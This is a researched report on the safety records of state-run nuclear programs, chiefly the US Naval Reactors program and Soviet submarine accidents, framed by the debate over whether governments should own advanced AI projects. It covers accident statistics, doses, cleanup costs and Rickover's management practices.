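# Safety records of state-run nuclear weapons and naval reactor programs, and what they imply for a state-run AI project

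## The question and the programs it concerns

Since the 1940s, governments have owned and directed nuclear weapons plants, stocks of warheads and fleets of nuclear-powered warships. In such programs, a reactor can melt, a worker can put too much plutonium in one vessel, a bomber can crash with a weapon on board, or waste can leak into a river. Several of these accidents have happened, though some programs ran for decades without a serious one. Historians, engineers, auditors and epidemiologists have studied this record, which bears on whether governments manage the risk of catastrophe well when they run a hazardous technology themselves.

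Artificial intelligence has brought that question to a new audience. Daalder, in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, argues that states should own the most capable AI systems as they own nuclear weapons. Adam Thierer argues the opposite in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. They disagree partly about history, and readers can check the history without first settling what AI is like.

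### The programs

The American weapons program began in 1942 as the Manhattan Engineer District, a branch of the Army Corps of Engineers. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred it to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). In October 1974 President Ford signed a law that split the AEC into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which took over research and weapons production. According to the Department of Energy's chronology, the research administration merged into that department on October 1, 1977. Since 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the department, has run the weapons work.

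The agencies in charge changed, but the work continued at many of the same sites. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025) reports that at the end of the 1980s more than 115,000 people worked on nuclear weapons and their components at 14 facilities in 12 states. It also reports that over the Cold War the country produced 103.4 metric tons of plutonium and 1,045 metric tons of highly enriched uranium, and set off 1,054 nuclear test explosions. Eight sites remain in the weapons complex today.

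Naval Reactors is the joint office of the Navy and the Department of Energy that controls every US naval reactor from design to disposal. It dates from August 1948, when the Navy put Captain Hyman Rickover in charge of a new nuclear power branch. Rickover ran the program for more than 33 years. According to the Department of Energy's *The U.S. Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), it now operates 97 reactors, most in submarines and aircraft carriers. Its statute makes it responsible for radiation control, environmental safety and health matters as well as the machinery.

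The US military has its own safety record as custodian of finished weapons. *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* forwards a paper which recalls that the 1946 act gave the civilian AEC custody of the weapons in peacetime. That began to change in August 1950, when some non-nuclear components went to bases in Britain. Today the Department of Defense operates the missiles, aircraft and submarines, and the Department of Energy designs, builds and maintains the warheads. A bomber crash or a false radar warning is therefore part of the armed forces' record, while a spill at a plutonium plant is part of the Energy Department's.

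In the Soviet Union, one chain of command covered the development, production and testing of nuclear weapons and their delivery to the armed forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *Ministry for Atomic Energy (Minatom)* lists the bodies in charge as the First Main Directorate from 1945 to 1953 and then the Ministry of Medium Machine-Building until 1986. Stalin gave the bomb project to Lavrentiy Beria, who had risen through the secret police, according to the Nuclear Museum's timeline of Beria's career. The reactors at Chernobyl were among the civilian descendants of the ministry's plutonium reactors.

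### What "state-run" means

Contractors employ nearly everyone who works at American weapons sites. The Congressional Research Service puts NNSA's total workforce at 62,465. Around 2,000 of these workers are federal staff at its headquarters and field offices, a number that Congress limits.

This arrangement, usually called government-owned, contractor-operated, dates from World War II. The physicists and manufacturing engineers who could make a bomb did not work for the federal government, according to the Department of Energy's *Discussion of the Origin, Characteristics, and Significance* (2007), a guide to the department's operating contracts. So the Corps of Engineers hired them through universities and companies. The government owned the land, buildings and equipment, and the contractor supplied the managers and workforce.

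Hanford, the wartime plutonium site in Washington State, shows how much power a contractor could have. General Leslie Groves, who led the Manhattan Project, wanted DuPont, a maker of explosives and chemicals, to design, build and run it. DuPont's engineers reviewed the science and rated the odds of regular production by 1945 as poor. The company took the job anyway, on terms that the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company* sets out. DuPont insisted on complete control. It refused any profit, because critics had called it a "merchant of death" after the First World War, and accepted a fee of one dollar. In return the government indemnified it against any losses or liabilities. DuPont left in 1946, as it had said it would, and General Electric took over. Four years later the AEC asked DuPont to build new reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina. DuPont's president agreed to consider this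 only if the company had full responsibility for the reactors and President Truman confirmed in a letter that the project mattered to national security. DuPont ran Savannah River until April 1989.

The University of California agreed in 1943 to manage Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first bombs, and did so alone for more than sixty years. Since 2006, according to the University of California's *UC National Laboratories*, the university has been one member of the companies that operate the laboratory. The Exchange Monitor reported that NNSA cancelled the first company's contract after a run of safety and management failures, although options could have extended it into 2026. The university was also a partner in the team that won the next contract.

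In 1951 the AEC compared its relationship with its contractors to that between an industrial company and its branch offices. The AEC set the objectives, held legal responsibility for the program, had a right to full information about the contractor's work, and could exercise whatever control it found necessary. The contractor was to use its own "initiative and ingenuity" within those limits. In 1982 the Supreme Court found that under the same contracts the contractors had "substantial autonomy" in operations and procurement, subject to the government's general direction.

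A state-run program is a hazardous technology program that a government owns, funds and directs, even if contractors do the daily work. The degree of state control varies. It was greatest in the Soviet ministry, where state enterprises did everything. Naval Reactors has nearly as much control, but it relies more on private companies. A contractor, currently Fluor Marine Propulsion, operates its laboratories, and two private shipyards build its ships, but headquarters engineers make all the major technical decisions and Navy crews run the reactors at sea. State control is looser at the weapons plants, and it was looser still at Hanford under DuPont.

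An accident at an American weapons plant is hard to use as evidence for or against either governments or companies, because a company ran the plant while the state set the production goals, paid the bills and often carried the liability. The record of a contractor with an indemnity also shows little about private ownership, because the prospect of losing their own money is supposed to make private owners careful, and the contractor doesn't face it. The AEC arrangement does provide evidence about self-regulation, in which the body that runs a hazardous program also sets and enforces its safety rules. Congress added an outside safety adviser for the weapons sites, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, much later.

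### Fission, heat and waste

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, in practice usually uranium-235 or plutonium-239, when a neutron strikes it. The split releases energy, two or three neutrons, and two lighter nuclei (fission products), most of which are radioactive. The new neutrons may split more nuclei, escape, or be absorbed by other material.

Whether a chain reaction grows or dies out depends on the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, which physicists write as *k*. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. If *k* is exactly 1, the reaction holds steady, which is called criticality and is the normal state of a running reactor. Above 1 the reaction grows, and the growth compounds. With *k* at 1.01, it grows about 20,000-fold over a thousand generations of neutrons, which take a tiny fraction of a second in a lump of fissile metal. Reactors are controllable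 because a small share of the neutrons, under one percent, emerges seconds late from decaying fission products. If operators keep *k* so close to 1 that the reaction depends on these late neutrons, it changes slowly enough for them to respond.

The value of *k* depends on the shape of the material and its surroundings as well as on the amount. A plutonium solution that is safe in a long thin pipe can go critical in a round tank, because fewer neutrons escape through the surface. Nearby water or a person's hands can reflect neutrons back into the material. A criticality accident is an unintended self-sustaining chain reaction. It rarely produces much of an explosion, but its burst of radiation can kill anyone nearby.

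Inserting control rods stops fission within seconds, but the fission products left in the fuel keep decaying and giving off heat. This decay heat is around 6 or 7 percent of full power at shutdown and about half a percent a day later. For a large power reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, half a percent is 15 megawatts, roughly the output of 6,000 electric kettles. If cooling fails, the fuel can melt hours after shutdown.

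Plutonium production adds a chemical problem. Plutonium forms when uranium-238, the common form of uranium, absorbs a neutron inside a reactor. A tonne of uranium irradiated for weapons yields somewhat less than a kilogram of plutonium. At that yield, producing the 103.4 tons of American plutonium would have required dissolving something like a hundred thousand tonnes of uranium. A plant dissolves the fuel in acid and separates the plutonium with solvents. The fission products stay behind in the liquid, which is corrosive, intensely radioactive and hot from its own decay, and nothing can speed up that decay. Most of this liquid went into tanks.

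Two units measure radioactive material, and two measure what it does to a body.

- **Becquerel:** one atomic decay per second. A banana, which contains natural radioactive potassium, has about 15 becquerels.
- **Curie:** 37 billion becquerels, the older unit and the usual one in American records. A household smoke detector commonly holds about a millionth of a curie, so a curie is a million smoke detectors.
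- **Gray:** one joule of radiation energy absorbed per kilogram of the body. About four gray to the whole body kills roughly half the people who receive it and get no treatment, and yet the energy involved is about that of a small sip of hot coffee. The damage comes from where the energy lands, in the molecules that cells need to divide.
- **Sievert:** the gray adjusted for how harmful each type of radiation is and which organs it hits. People receive on average about 2.4 thousandths of a sievert (2.4 millisieverts) a year from rocks, air, food and cosmic rays.

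Curies measure how much radioactivity is present, and sieverts measure the dose a person receives, so converting between them requires knowing who was exposed and how. A tank can hold millions of curies and give its neighbours no dose, provided that nothing gets out. A speck of plutonium dust has a tiny activity, but in the lung it can deliver a serious dose over the years.

### Four things a "safety record" can mean

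"Safety record" most often refers to catastrophes avoided, such as an accidental nuclear detonation or a reactor core spread over a harbour. This kind of record matters most to anyone thinking about catastrophic risk, but it is the hardest to measure because the count is at or near zero, and a zero may come from good management or from luck.

Harm to workers is a separate category. Even plants with no publicly known accidents exposed their staff to radiation and toxic chemicals. Harm to the public includes releases into air and water, and the illnesses that followed or may have followed. The last category is the waste and contamination left for later generations in tanks, soil and groundwater. Much of it came from disposal practices that were ordinary at the time, so nobody counted it as an accident. Congress and the executive branch paid serious attention to it only when the Cold War ended.

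A program can do well on one of these and badly on another. People misunderstand each other when one side uses "safety record" to mean catastrophes and the other uses it to mean leaking tanks.

The evidence comes in several kinds, each with a different reach.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Operating statistics | How often accidents happened per reactor-year (one reactor in operation for one year) | The risk of an accident too rare to have happened yet |
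| Studies of organizations | How people train, report faults and make decisions | Whether those habits caused the good results |
| Accident investigations | The chain of causes in one event | How common the same causes are where nothing went wrong |
| Declassified files | Near misses: events that could have become catastrophes and did not | What remains secret |
| Dose measurements and health studies | Illness and death among workers and neighbours, decades later included | Effects too small to separate from ordinary disease |
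| Surveys and audits | The extent of contamination and the estimated cost of cleaning it up | Whether another kind of owner would have done better |
| Oversight records | Faults that outside inspectors found, and whether the operator fixed them | Faults that no inspector saw |
| Statistical comparisons | Differences between public and private operators of similar plants | Weapons programs, which have no private counterpart |

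Two biases affect all of this evidence. First, the operators write much of the record. The Department of Energy says in its account of Naval Reactors that the program's annual environmental reports since the 1960s prove it has had no adverse effect on human health or the environment. That may well be true, but the office that wrote those reports also runs the reactors and is in charge of radiation control. Contractors have a similar interest in reporting good results to the agency that can cancel their contracts.

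The other bias comes from secrecy. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) is one of the main sources on where American weapons were and who held them, and the public version still has deletions throughout, including exact numbers. Secrecy hides some events better than others. Fallout from a burning reactor crosses borders and foreign laboratories detect it, whereas a worker's overexposure in a closed plant or the near detonation of a warhead may be recorded only in a secret file. So the record is probably most reliable on the largest accidents and least reliable on worker doses and near misses. It also makes whichever government has opened fewer of its files look safer, which matters for any comparison between the American and Soviet programs.

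## Operating statistics: the reactor record of the US Navy

The Department of Energy reports that by the end of 2024, Naval Reactors had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years and its ships had steamed more than 177 million miles. Its 97 reactors add about 97 reactor-years a year, so the total will have reached about 7,700 by the end of 2025.

The department says that over that whole period there has "never been a reactor accident" and no release of radioactivity has harmed human health or the environment. The Navy uses "reactor accident" only for core damage that lets fission products escape. A coolant leak doesn't count, nor does a fire or collision that leaves the core intact. The sinkings of USS *Thresher* in 1963 and USS *Scorpion* in 1968 don't count either, because surveys of the wrecks found traces of radioactive cobalt from the cooling water but no sign of leaking fuel (Mueller,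 Blackburn and Gellender, 2026, *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships*). The claim about releases is weaker because it only rules out harm, and the program does release radioactivity, which it reports.

Mueller and co-authors work for Naval Reactors, whose director, an admiral, approves their reports. They publish a set each year, and the May 2026 set covers 2025.

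The program also claims that no incident at its laboratories and training reactors has ever given anyone an external dose of 10 rem or more, the level at which the Department of Energy appoints an accident investigation board (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson 2026, *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities*). Ten rem is 100 millisieverts, or about forty years of natural background radiation. The program makes the same claim for its ships and shipyards.

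A serious injury can fall below this threshold. In 1955 a radioactive particle lodged in a worker's ear canal and stayed there for about nine days. The worker lost 65 percent of the hearing in that ear and won compensation in 1959. The case evidently doesn't count as an exception to the claim, presumably because the dose was so localized.

### What zero accidents can show

If accidents happen independently at a constant average rate of *r* per reactor-year, the expected number over *T* reactor-years is *rT*. By the Poisson formula, the chance of seeing none is e^(−*rT*), where e is about 2.718.

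The highest accident rate reasonably consistent with a clean record, called the 95 percent upper bound, is the *r* at which the chance of seeing no accidents is 5 percent. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, *rT* must be about 3. With 7,700 reactor-years, *r* is 3/7,700, or about one accident per 2,600 reactor-years. If the true rate were higher, the chance of a clean record would be below 5 percent. For 97 reactors, the bound is one accident somewhere in the fleet every 27 years.

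| True accident rate | Accidents expected in 7,700 reactor-years | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 reactor-years | 7.7 | 0.05% |
| One per 2,600 | 3.0 | 5% |
| One per 5,000 | 1.5 | 21% |
| One per 10,000 | 0.8 | 46% |
| One per 100,000 | 0.08 | 93% |

The record therefore rules out a bad program, but it isn't enough to distinguish a fairly good one from an excellent one. American commercial power reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with one melted core, at Three Mile Island in 1979, which puts them on the middle row of the table. A navy with the same accident rate would have had about a one-in-five chance of a clean record.

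Even that comparison slightly favors the Navy, because it treats the commercial accident rate as known when the estimate is based on a single accident. A fairer test pools the two records, which total about 12,700 reactor-years and one accident. If both groups had the same underlying rate, the chance that the accident would be commercial is the commercial share of reactor-years, 5,000 out of 12,700, or 39 percent. If we also count Fermi 1, a demonstration breeder reactor near Detroit where some fuel melted in 1966, there are two accidents, and the chance that both would be commercial is about 15 percent. Neither result comes close to showing that the Navy is safer.

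The Navy would need about 15,000 accident-free reactor-years to rule out a rate of one accident per 5,000 reactor-years with the same confidence. A fleet of today's size would take another 75 years to reach that total.

### Why a naval reactor-year is different

The calculation treats all reactor-years as alike, but several differences make the Navy's zero more impressive. A commercial plant usually runs at steady full power on solid ground, while a warship's reactor has to change power often and quickly, and its designers must allow for battle shock. The operators are Navy crews, many of them young enlisted sailors, with no scientists or engineers on board to consult. The crew also sleeps close to the reactor and depends on it for air and water, so everyone on board has a strong interest in its condition but nowhere to go if it fails.

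Other differences make a record of zero reactor accidents easier to achieve. Naval cores are small. Their exact power is secret, but public estimates for a submarine reactor are around 150 to 200 megawatts of heat, against 3,000 for a large power plant. A day after shutdown, the submarine reactor gives off about one megawatt of decay heat, compared with 15 for the power plant, and the surrounding ocean can absorb it. If seawater floods the reactor, it cools the fuel.

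Naval reactors also do less work in a year. Dividing 177 million miles by 7,600 reactor-years gives about 23,000 miles per reactor-year, which a ship making 15 knots covers in a little over two months. Carriers have two reactors each, and training reactors don't travel, so the average understates how far a typical submarine goes. Even if a submarine travels twice the average, its reactor spends much of the year at low power or shut down. That matters because decay heat depends on how hard a reactor has recently run.

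Weighing these differences is a matter of judgment. Probably, a naval core is harder to melt than a commercial one, but its crew faces more situations that could lead to a meltdown. The program's small size and few reactor designs also help, but the accident count can't show how much of the safety record comes from good management and how much from forgiving reactors.

### Smaller events

A record of zero accidents teaches little, so smaller events, which happen often enough to show a trend, ought to be more informative. Naval Reactors tracks them and uses the term "deficiency" for anything involving radiation that someone could have done better. But the program has repeatedly widened its definition of "incident," a more serious category, to include smaller errors, so counts from different years aren't comparable, as Mueller and co-authors concede. Widening the definition is good practice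 for a manager who wants to hear about mistakes early, but it deprives outsiders of the consistent series that would be most useful to them.

Some individual events are public. In April 1973 the submarine USS *Guardfish* leaked primary coolant, the water that circulates through the core, while submerged in the Pacific. The crew surfaced, ventilated and decontaminated the boat, and the Navy sent four men to hospital for monitoring. In 2008 the Navy found that USS *Houston* had been leaking slightly radioactive water, possibly for two years, on a route that included ports in Japan, Guam and Hawaii. The Navy estimated the total radioactivity released at less than half a microcurie, less than a household smoke detector commonly holds. Neither event damaged a core. The *Houston* leak is troubling mainly because it went unnoticed for so long.

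The routine releases are also small. Since 1971 the ships and their bases have released less than 0.002 curie a year of long-lived gamma radioactivity within 12 miles of shore, according to Mueller and colleagues. This figure excludes the fleet's annual releases of up to 200 curies of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, nearly all of it far out at sea, and up to 100 curies of carbon-14. The omission is defensible, because both give off weak radiation and a single commercial nuclear station releases more tritium than the whole Navy. Still, the fleet's total releases are up to 150,000 times the 0.002-curie figure.

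### Doses and injuries

The dose record is better evidence than the accident count because it is based on tens of thousands of measurements a year. In 2025, monitored fleet personnel received an average of 0.006 rem (0.06 millisieverts) and shipyard workers 0.009 rem, according to *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026). The average at the program's laboratories and training reactors was 0.005 rem. Shipyard work adds about 4 percent to a worker's natural background dose.

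The combined radiation dose of everyone in the fleet and shipyards in 2025 was about 2 percent of its 1966 peak, although the Navy now operates 17 percent more nuclear ships and has about three times as many in overhaul. The program adopted an annual limit of 5 rem in 1967, 27 years before that became the federal limit, and nobody has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979. Fifty years of falling doses are unlikely to be luck. They show that the program controls routine radiation work very well, which is some reason to expect it to be careful elsewhere.

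*Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (Mueller, Gang and Petit, 2026) gives a rate of 0.73 recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked for Naval Reactors' civilian workforce in 2025, compared with 2.6 for American industry in 2024. The comparison favors the program because general industry includes warehouses and factories, while the program's figure covers laboratories and training sites. It excludes the ships and shipyards, where other Navy offices are responsible for ordinary workplace safety. The Department of Energy as a whole, which includes the weapons plants, had almost the same rate as Naval Reactors, 0.72. Naval Reactors had a higher rate of injuries that keep people off work, 0.29 against the department's 0.16.

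Near misses at the same sites, meaning events that could have caused serious injury, rose from 39 in 2024 to 51 in 2025, the most in five years. In most of those involving work at height, subcontractors failed to use proper fall protection. These sites have had no work-related deaths since 1986.

Injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of a reactor accident, because slips and strains have different causes from core damage. BP's managers were reassured by low injury rates at their Texas City refinery before an explosion there killed 15 people in 2005.

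### Health studies and compensation claims

Several groups of epidemiologists have looked for cancer among the program's workers. A 1991 Johns Hopkins University report covered more than 70,000 shipyard workers, and the university expanded the work to more than 370,000 in 2022. Yale and New York University studied submariners. In its general account of the program, the Department of Energy says that none of these studies linked cancer to radiation. In the more careful technical reports, Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that one further study, of a limited population, found a slight rise in leukemia with increasing dose.

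The latest analysis of the Hopkins data found that radiation workers had lower overall cancer mortality than other shipyard workers. This is common, partly because employers medically screen people before giving them such jobs. The radiation workers had more lung and airway cancers, however, which the researchers thought smoking and asbestos might explain. Mueller and colleagues describe the leukemia results as consistent with other studies of low doses. That consistency offers limited reassurance, because the large study they cite of nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States found that leukemia deaths rose with dose.

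Studies of this kind were unlikely to settle the matter because the expected effect is so small. By the standard risk estimate, if 10,000 workers each receive 1 rem over a career, about four more of them will die of cancer, in addition to the 2,000 who would die of it anyway. Chance alone makes that 2,000 vary by about 40 in either direction, ten times the expected effect. A simple comparison of death rates would need something like four million exposed workers to detect the effect, so one would expect a finding of "no discernible correlation" whether the risk is zero or equal to the standard estimate. The studies do exclude a large effect, which the doses already made improbable.

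Compensation claims are a messier source. The program's table lists 1,902 claims for radiation injury over the program's history, 73 of them successful, and the Navy considers all 73 awards unjustified. In 2020 the program discovered that earlier editions of the table had missed 43 awards by the Department of Veterans Affairs, because the data it had received were incomplete. In 2023 it stopped adding new veterans' claims to the table, saying that the awards lacked scientific support. In 2025 alone veterans filed 1,640 such claims and won 128.

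The Navy may well be right about causation. Nearly nine in ten of the lifetime doses in those claims were under 1 rem, and the veterans' department considers factors other than dose. But the Navy, as the reactors' operator, decides which of another agency's decisions to include in its own safety statistics, and it discloses the omission only in a footnote.

### The cost of cleaning up

When the Navy closed the Charleston and Mare Island shipyards in 1996, workers surveyed more than five million square feet at each and removed only a few microcuries of radioactivity left by the naval reactor program.

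The laboratories and land-based test reactors have left contamination that still has to be cleaned up. Naval Reactors' fiscal 2025 estimate of the total cleanup cost, known as its environmental liability, was $6.5 billion, according to *Environmental Liabilities* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The estimate covers four sites owned by the Department of Energy. It excludes the ships, whose defueled reactor compartments the Navy buries at Hanford, with 145 buried so far.

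Officials call the $6.5 billion an upper limit, and recent experience supports this. In 2019 Naval Reactors arranged for the Department of Energy's cleanup office to do most of the demolition. The first completed project, a prototype submarine reactor in Idaho, cost about $117 million, compared with an estimate of $870 million. The cleanup office expects to spend about $1 billion on all the planned work, which Naval Reactors had estimated at $5.8 billion. Officials told GAO that at the funding levels before 2018, Naval Reactors would have needed more than a century to finish alone.

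Part of the gap comes from the program's strictness. Its staff used to apply the rules for a working reactor site to buildings they were about to demolish, and sometimes removed individual sources of radioactivity first. The cleanup office instead matches its precautions to the hazard.

The liability includes contaminated soil as well as old concrete. At the Bettis laboratory in Pennsylvania, the program collects and treats rainwater to keep soil contamination from spreading and threatening nearby water. Still, $6.5 billion is a little over one percent of the half-trillion dollars or more that the department expects to spend on cleanup nationwide, most of it at sites that made weapons.

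### Who checks the figures

Naval Reactors produces nearly all of these numbers, but outsiders have examined parts of the record. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health reviewed radiation controls at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in 1983 and found the dose data complete. After a 14-month review of the program's laboratories, GAO reported in 1991 that the laboratories measured exposures accurately and that doses were lower than at commercial plants and other Energy Department sites. The Environmental Protection Agency and state governments checked the closed shipyards before the Navy released them.

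These reviews were favorable, but the audit sections of the 2026 dose reports cite no outside review later than 1991. Mueller and colleagues write that the Environmental Protection Agency "previously" conducted independent harbor surveys. The laboratory that now cross-checks the Navy's samples belongs to the Department of Energy, which runs the program jointly with the Navy.

Foreign port visits provide a different check on the central claim that no reactor accident has occurred. American nuclear warships are welcome in more than 150 ports abroad, and a large release of fission products in or near one would be very hard to hide. Minor core damage that happened far out at sea and stayed contained within the ship would be easier to hide. There is no evidence that this has happened, and the workforce is large enough that a seventy-year secret is unlikely, but no public inspection record rules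 it out.

### The Soviet navy

The Soviet Union ran a nuclear fleet of comparable size, building roughly 250 nuclear submarines, many with two reactors each. Its government kept the accidents secret, so most accounts date from the late 1980s or later, and the death tolls given here are the ones historians usually cite.

On 4 July 1961, the cooling circuit of the missile submarine K-19 leaked in the North Atlantic. The reactor shut down, but decay heat kept heating the fuel, and the boat had no backup cooling system. Sailors went into the reactor compartment in relays and welded together a makeshift water line. The line cooled the reactor, but eight of the sailors died of radiation sickness within about three weeks.

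K-27 was an experimental boat that used a molten mixture of lead and bismuth to cool its reactors. In May 1968 impurities in the metal blocked part of one core, some of the fuel melted, and nine men died.

The third accident happened in port in August 1985, while workers at Chazhma Bay, near Vladivostok, were refueling K-431. A crane raised the reactor lid and the attached control rods too far, and a chain reaction began at once. The resulting steam explosion killed ten people and contaminated the shipyard and the bay.

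A count of three Soviet accidents to none for the US Navy is not decisive by itself. If the two navies had equal accident rates and about the same number of reactor-years, the chance that all three accidents would be Soviet is one in eight. Each further Soviet accident halves that chance, and there were others, including an uncontrolled chain reaction during the refueling of K-11 in 1965. With five accidents, the chance would be about 3 percent. Secrecy probably makes the gap look smaller than it was. The evidence that the US Navy did better than the Soviet navy is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did better than American power companies.

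Both fleets were state-run, worked in secret and under military pressure, and largely policed themselves. Neither state ownership nor the basic physics of small reactors at sea, which favored both fleets, can explain why their records differ.

The accidents seem to have resulted from decisions about design and procedure. K-19 went to sea without a backup cooling system, which its designers could have included. Both navies tried liquid metal as a coolant, but the US Navy used it in only one submarine, USS *Seawolf*, and chose pressurized water for every later ship after *Seawolf*'s first refueling. The Soviet navy had a refueling accident in 1965 and still lost ten people to the same kind of error twenty years later. The reactor in an American *Virginia*-class submarine now carries enough fuel for the boat's planned 33-year life, so it should never need refueling.

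## Organizational studies: how Naval Reactors is run

The decisions that separated the American nuclear fleet from the Soviet one were made in a single Washington office, Naval Reactors. Hyman Rickover built the office, and much of his design is still in place. He doubted that anyone could learn management by reading about it, but in 1979 he wrote down nine principles for a new magazine for federal managers. Yang's *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors* reprints the article. NASA (2003) gives the most detailed outside description of the office. NASA's safety staff met with Naval Reactors several times to learn which of its practices NASA could adopt.

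### One office for the whole life of a reactor

The office that approves a naval reactor's design also oversees its construction and testing, trains the operators and writes the maintenance rules. In many large engineering programs, separate organizations do these jobs, and each can leave problems for the next. Rickover wanted people to still be there when problems surfaced. His first principle was that a person must feel he owns his job and will stay in it indefinitely, because a temporary custodian neglects the long term. He also thought that when responsibility is shared, nobody is responsible.

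In 2003 the headquarters had about 380 staff, 300 of them engineers. Twenty-five section heads reported directly to the director and generally had no more than two technical levels below them.

NASA traced how a technical decision moves through this structure. An engineer at one of the program's two laboratories writes a recommendation without first clearing it with headquarters, and must record any dissenting opinion and the reasons for rejecting it. At headquarters, the engineer in charge of that component drafts a reply and circulates it to every section whose work it affects. Each reviewer must accept both the part in his own field and the action as a whole. If the sections can't agree, the objectors write a dissent and the director decides. The director also receives a copy of every draft and can put any of them on hold.

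According to Yang's *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy*, Rickover took the pink copies home every night. When his officers protested that they couldn't keep track of everything their staff wrote, he answered that it was up to them to make sure he didn't know more about their shops than they did.

The reactor safety section is one of the 25 sections and has no special veto. It has no equipment to deliver, so it has little reason to trade safety against cost. Engineers remain responsible for their proposals even when the safety section agrees to them. This arrangement keeps engineers from treating safety as another department's problem, but it also means that one person decides serious disputes.

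### A director with two employers

Rickover held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission. Yang explains that he did so because, in the late 1940s, the commission doubted that a nuclear submarine was feasible and wanted its own scientists to study reactors first. With both posts, Rickover could tell the commission that something was a Navy priority and tell the Navy that it was a commission priority. The arrangement began as a way to get a submarine built, and its value for safety came later. The Energy Department post gives the director control of the laboratories and of radiation protection, and the Navy post gives him access to the ships and crews.

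The same independence made Rickover very hard to remove, and Congress kept him on active duty long past the normal retirement age. In July 1981 the new submarine USS *La Jolla* briefly lost control of its depth during a sea trial that Rickover was directing, and the Navy largely blamed him. Navy Secretary John Lehman already wanted him out, and Rickover left the following January, at 82.

President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 on February 1, 1982, to preserve the program's structure after its founder left. It set the director's term at eight years, which NASA describes as the longest fixed term in the American military, and Congress later put the arrangement into law. A director who serves eight years outlasts most of the officials who might press him to hurry, and he will probably still be in the job when the effects of a bad decision appear. But directors can leave early, as Admiral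 John Richardson did in 2015, when he became the Navy's top officer after less than three years in the job.

### Selecting and training operators

The director interviews every officer who applies to operate a reactor and decides whether to accept them. Rickover's interviews were notoriously unpleasant. Williams (2026) recalls in *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* that Rickover shortened the front legs of the candidate's chair so that the person kept sliding forward. Enlisted candidates come from high school and need good scores on special aptitude tests.

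A new operator trains for more than a year before qualifying, partly in classrooms and partly on working reactors, either on land or aboard a retired submarine moored at a pier. Operators must then requalify every two years. Most ships give written exams at least monthly, and once a year an outside examining board spends two or three days aboard, testing the engineering department and watching it respond to simulated emergencies. The board reports to both the ship's superiors and Naval Reactors, so a captain can't soften the results before they reach either one.

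When Rickover testified to Congress after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, he spoke mostly about selection and training, and little about regulations or management principles. The program also sends its headquarters engineers to school full time for six months. Since 1996 it has run a seminar on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which focuses on how engineers objected to the launch but failed to stop it. Senior NASA managers attended the 143rd session in May 2003, three and a half months after NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*.

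### Small faults and resident inspectors

A ship must report any departure from normal operation, including a mistake in training, and propose a way to prevent a repeat. Headquarters engineers review the proposal, the director gets a copy, and other crews learn from it. After an event, the site quickly gathers the people involved to establish the facts, without assigning blame. For the most significant events, there is a separate meeting to look for the causes.

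By the early 1990s the program's nine land-based reactors had produced about 12,000 such reports. GAO read more than 1,700 of them during its review of the laboratories and found mostly blown fuses, loose wires and procedural slips. Because these reports concern the reactor plant, they should give better warning of a reactor accident than injury rates do, but they still depend on crews reporting their own mistakes.

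Naval Reactors therefore keeps its own people at the contractors' plants. NASA counted about 70 at each laboratory and between 6 and 20 at each shipyard. They make unannounced checks on any shift and can stop unsafe work. The head of each office talks privately with the director at least every two weeks. Many of them return to senior jobs in Washington, which gives them a reason to understand the plants well, but perhaps also to avoid embarrassing the headquarters that will promote them.

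### Conservative design

By 2003 the program had put 27 reactor plant designs into 210 ships, or about eight ships per design. It avoids changing a design or procedure unless the benefit is clear, and it builds in wide margins so that a fault develops slowly and the crew has time to react. It also limits alarms to those that require a response. At Three Mile Island more than 50 alarms were already active before the accident, and about 100 more went off when it began.

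Rickover's wariness of the technology was part of this. At his last appearance before Congress, in January 1982, he called nuclear ships "a necessary evil" and said he would "sink them all." He also said he didn't think nuclear power was worth the radiation it created.

### *Thresher*, *Scorpion* and SUBSAFE

On April 10, 1963, USS *Thresher* sank during a deep-diving test off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy's court of inquiry thought the most likely cause was a failed pipe joint in the engine room, which sprayed seawater on electrical equipment and caused the reactor to shut down. Without propulsion, the crew couldn't drive the boat upward, and they couldn't blow the water out of the ballast tanks, probably because ice blocked the air lines. Some analysts have since argued that an electrical failure came before any flooding.

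The Navy doesn't count the sinking as a reactor accident, but an unplanned reactor shutdown probably helped cause it. The reactor went into its safe state as designed, but that state was dangerous to a boat near its maximum depth. Counting only melted cores would miss this kind of failure. Naval Reactors afterward changed its procedures so that crews could restart a reactor faster.

The sinking of *Thresher* exposed poor work on parts of the submarine outside the reactor plant. Before the submarine went to sea, the shipyard had tested 145 of its brazed pipe joints with ultrasound and found about one in seven below standard. Thousands of other joints went untested.

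In December 1963 the Navy set up the Submarine Safety Program, known as SUBSAFE, to make sure that a submarine's hull keeps water out and that the boat can get back to the surface if it floods. The program doesn't cover reactors, weapons or most fires. Every part it does cover needs written proof of what it is made of, who installed it and how it performed in tests. A part without that proof isn't certified, even if it works perfectly. A boat can lose its certification if its repairs don't meet the same rules.

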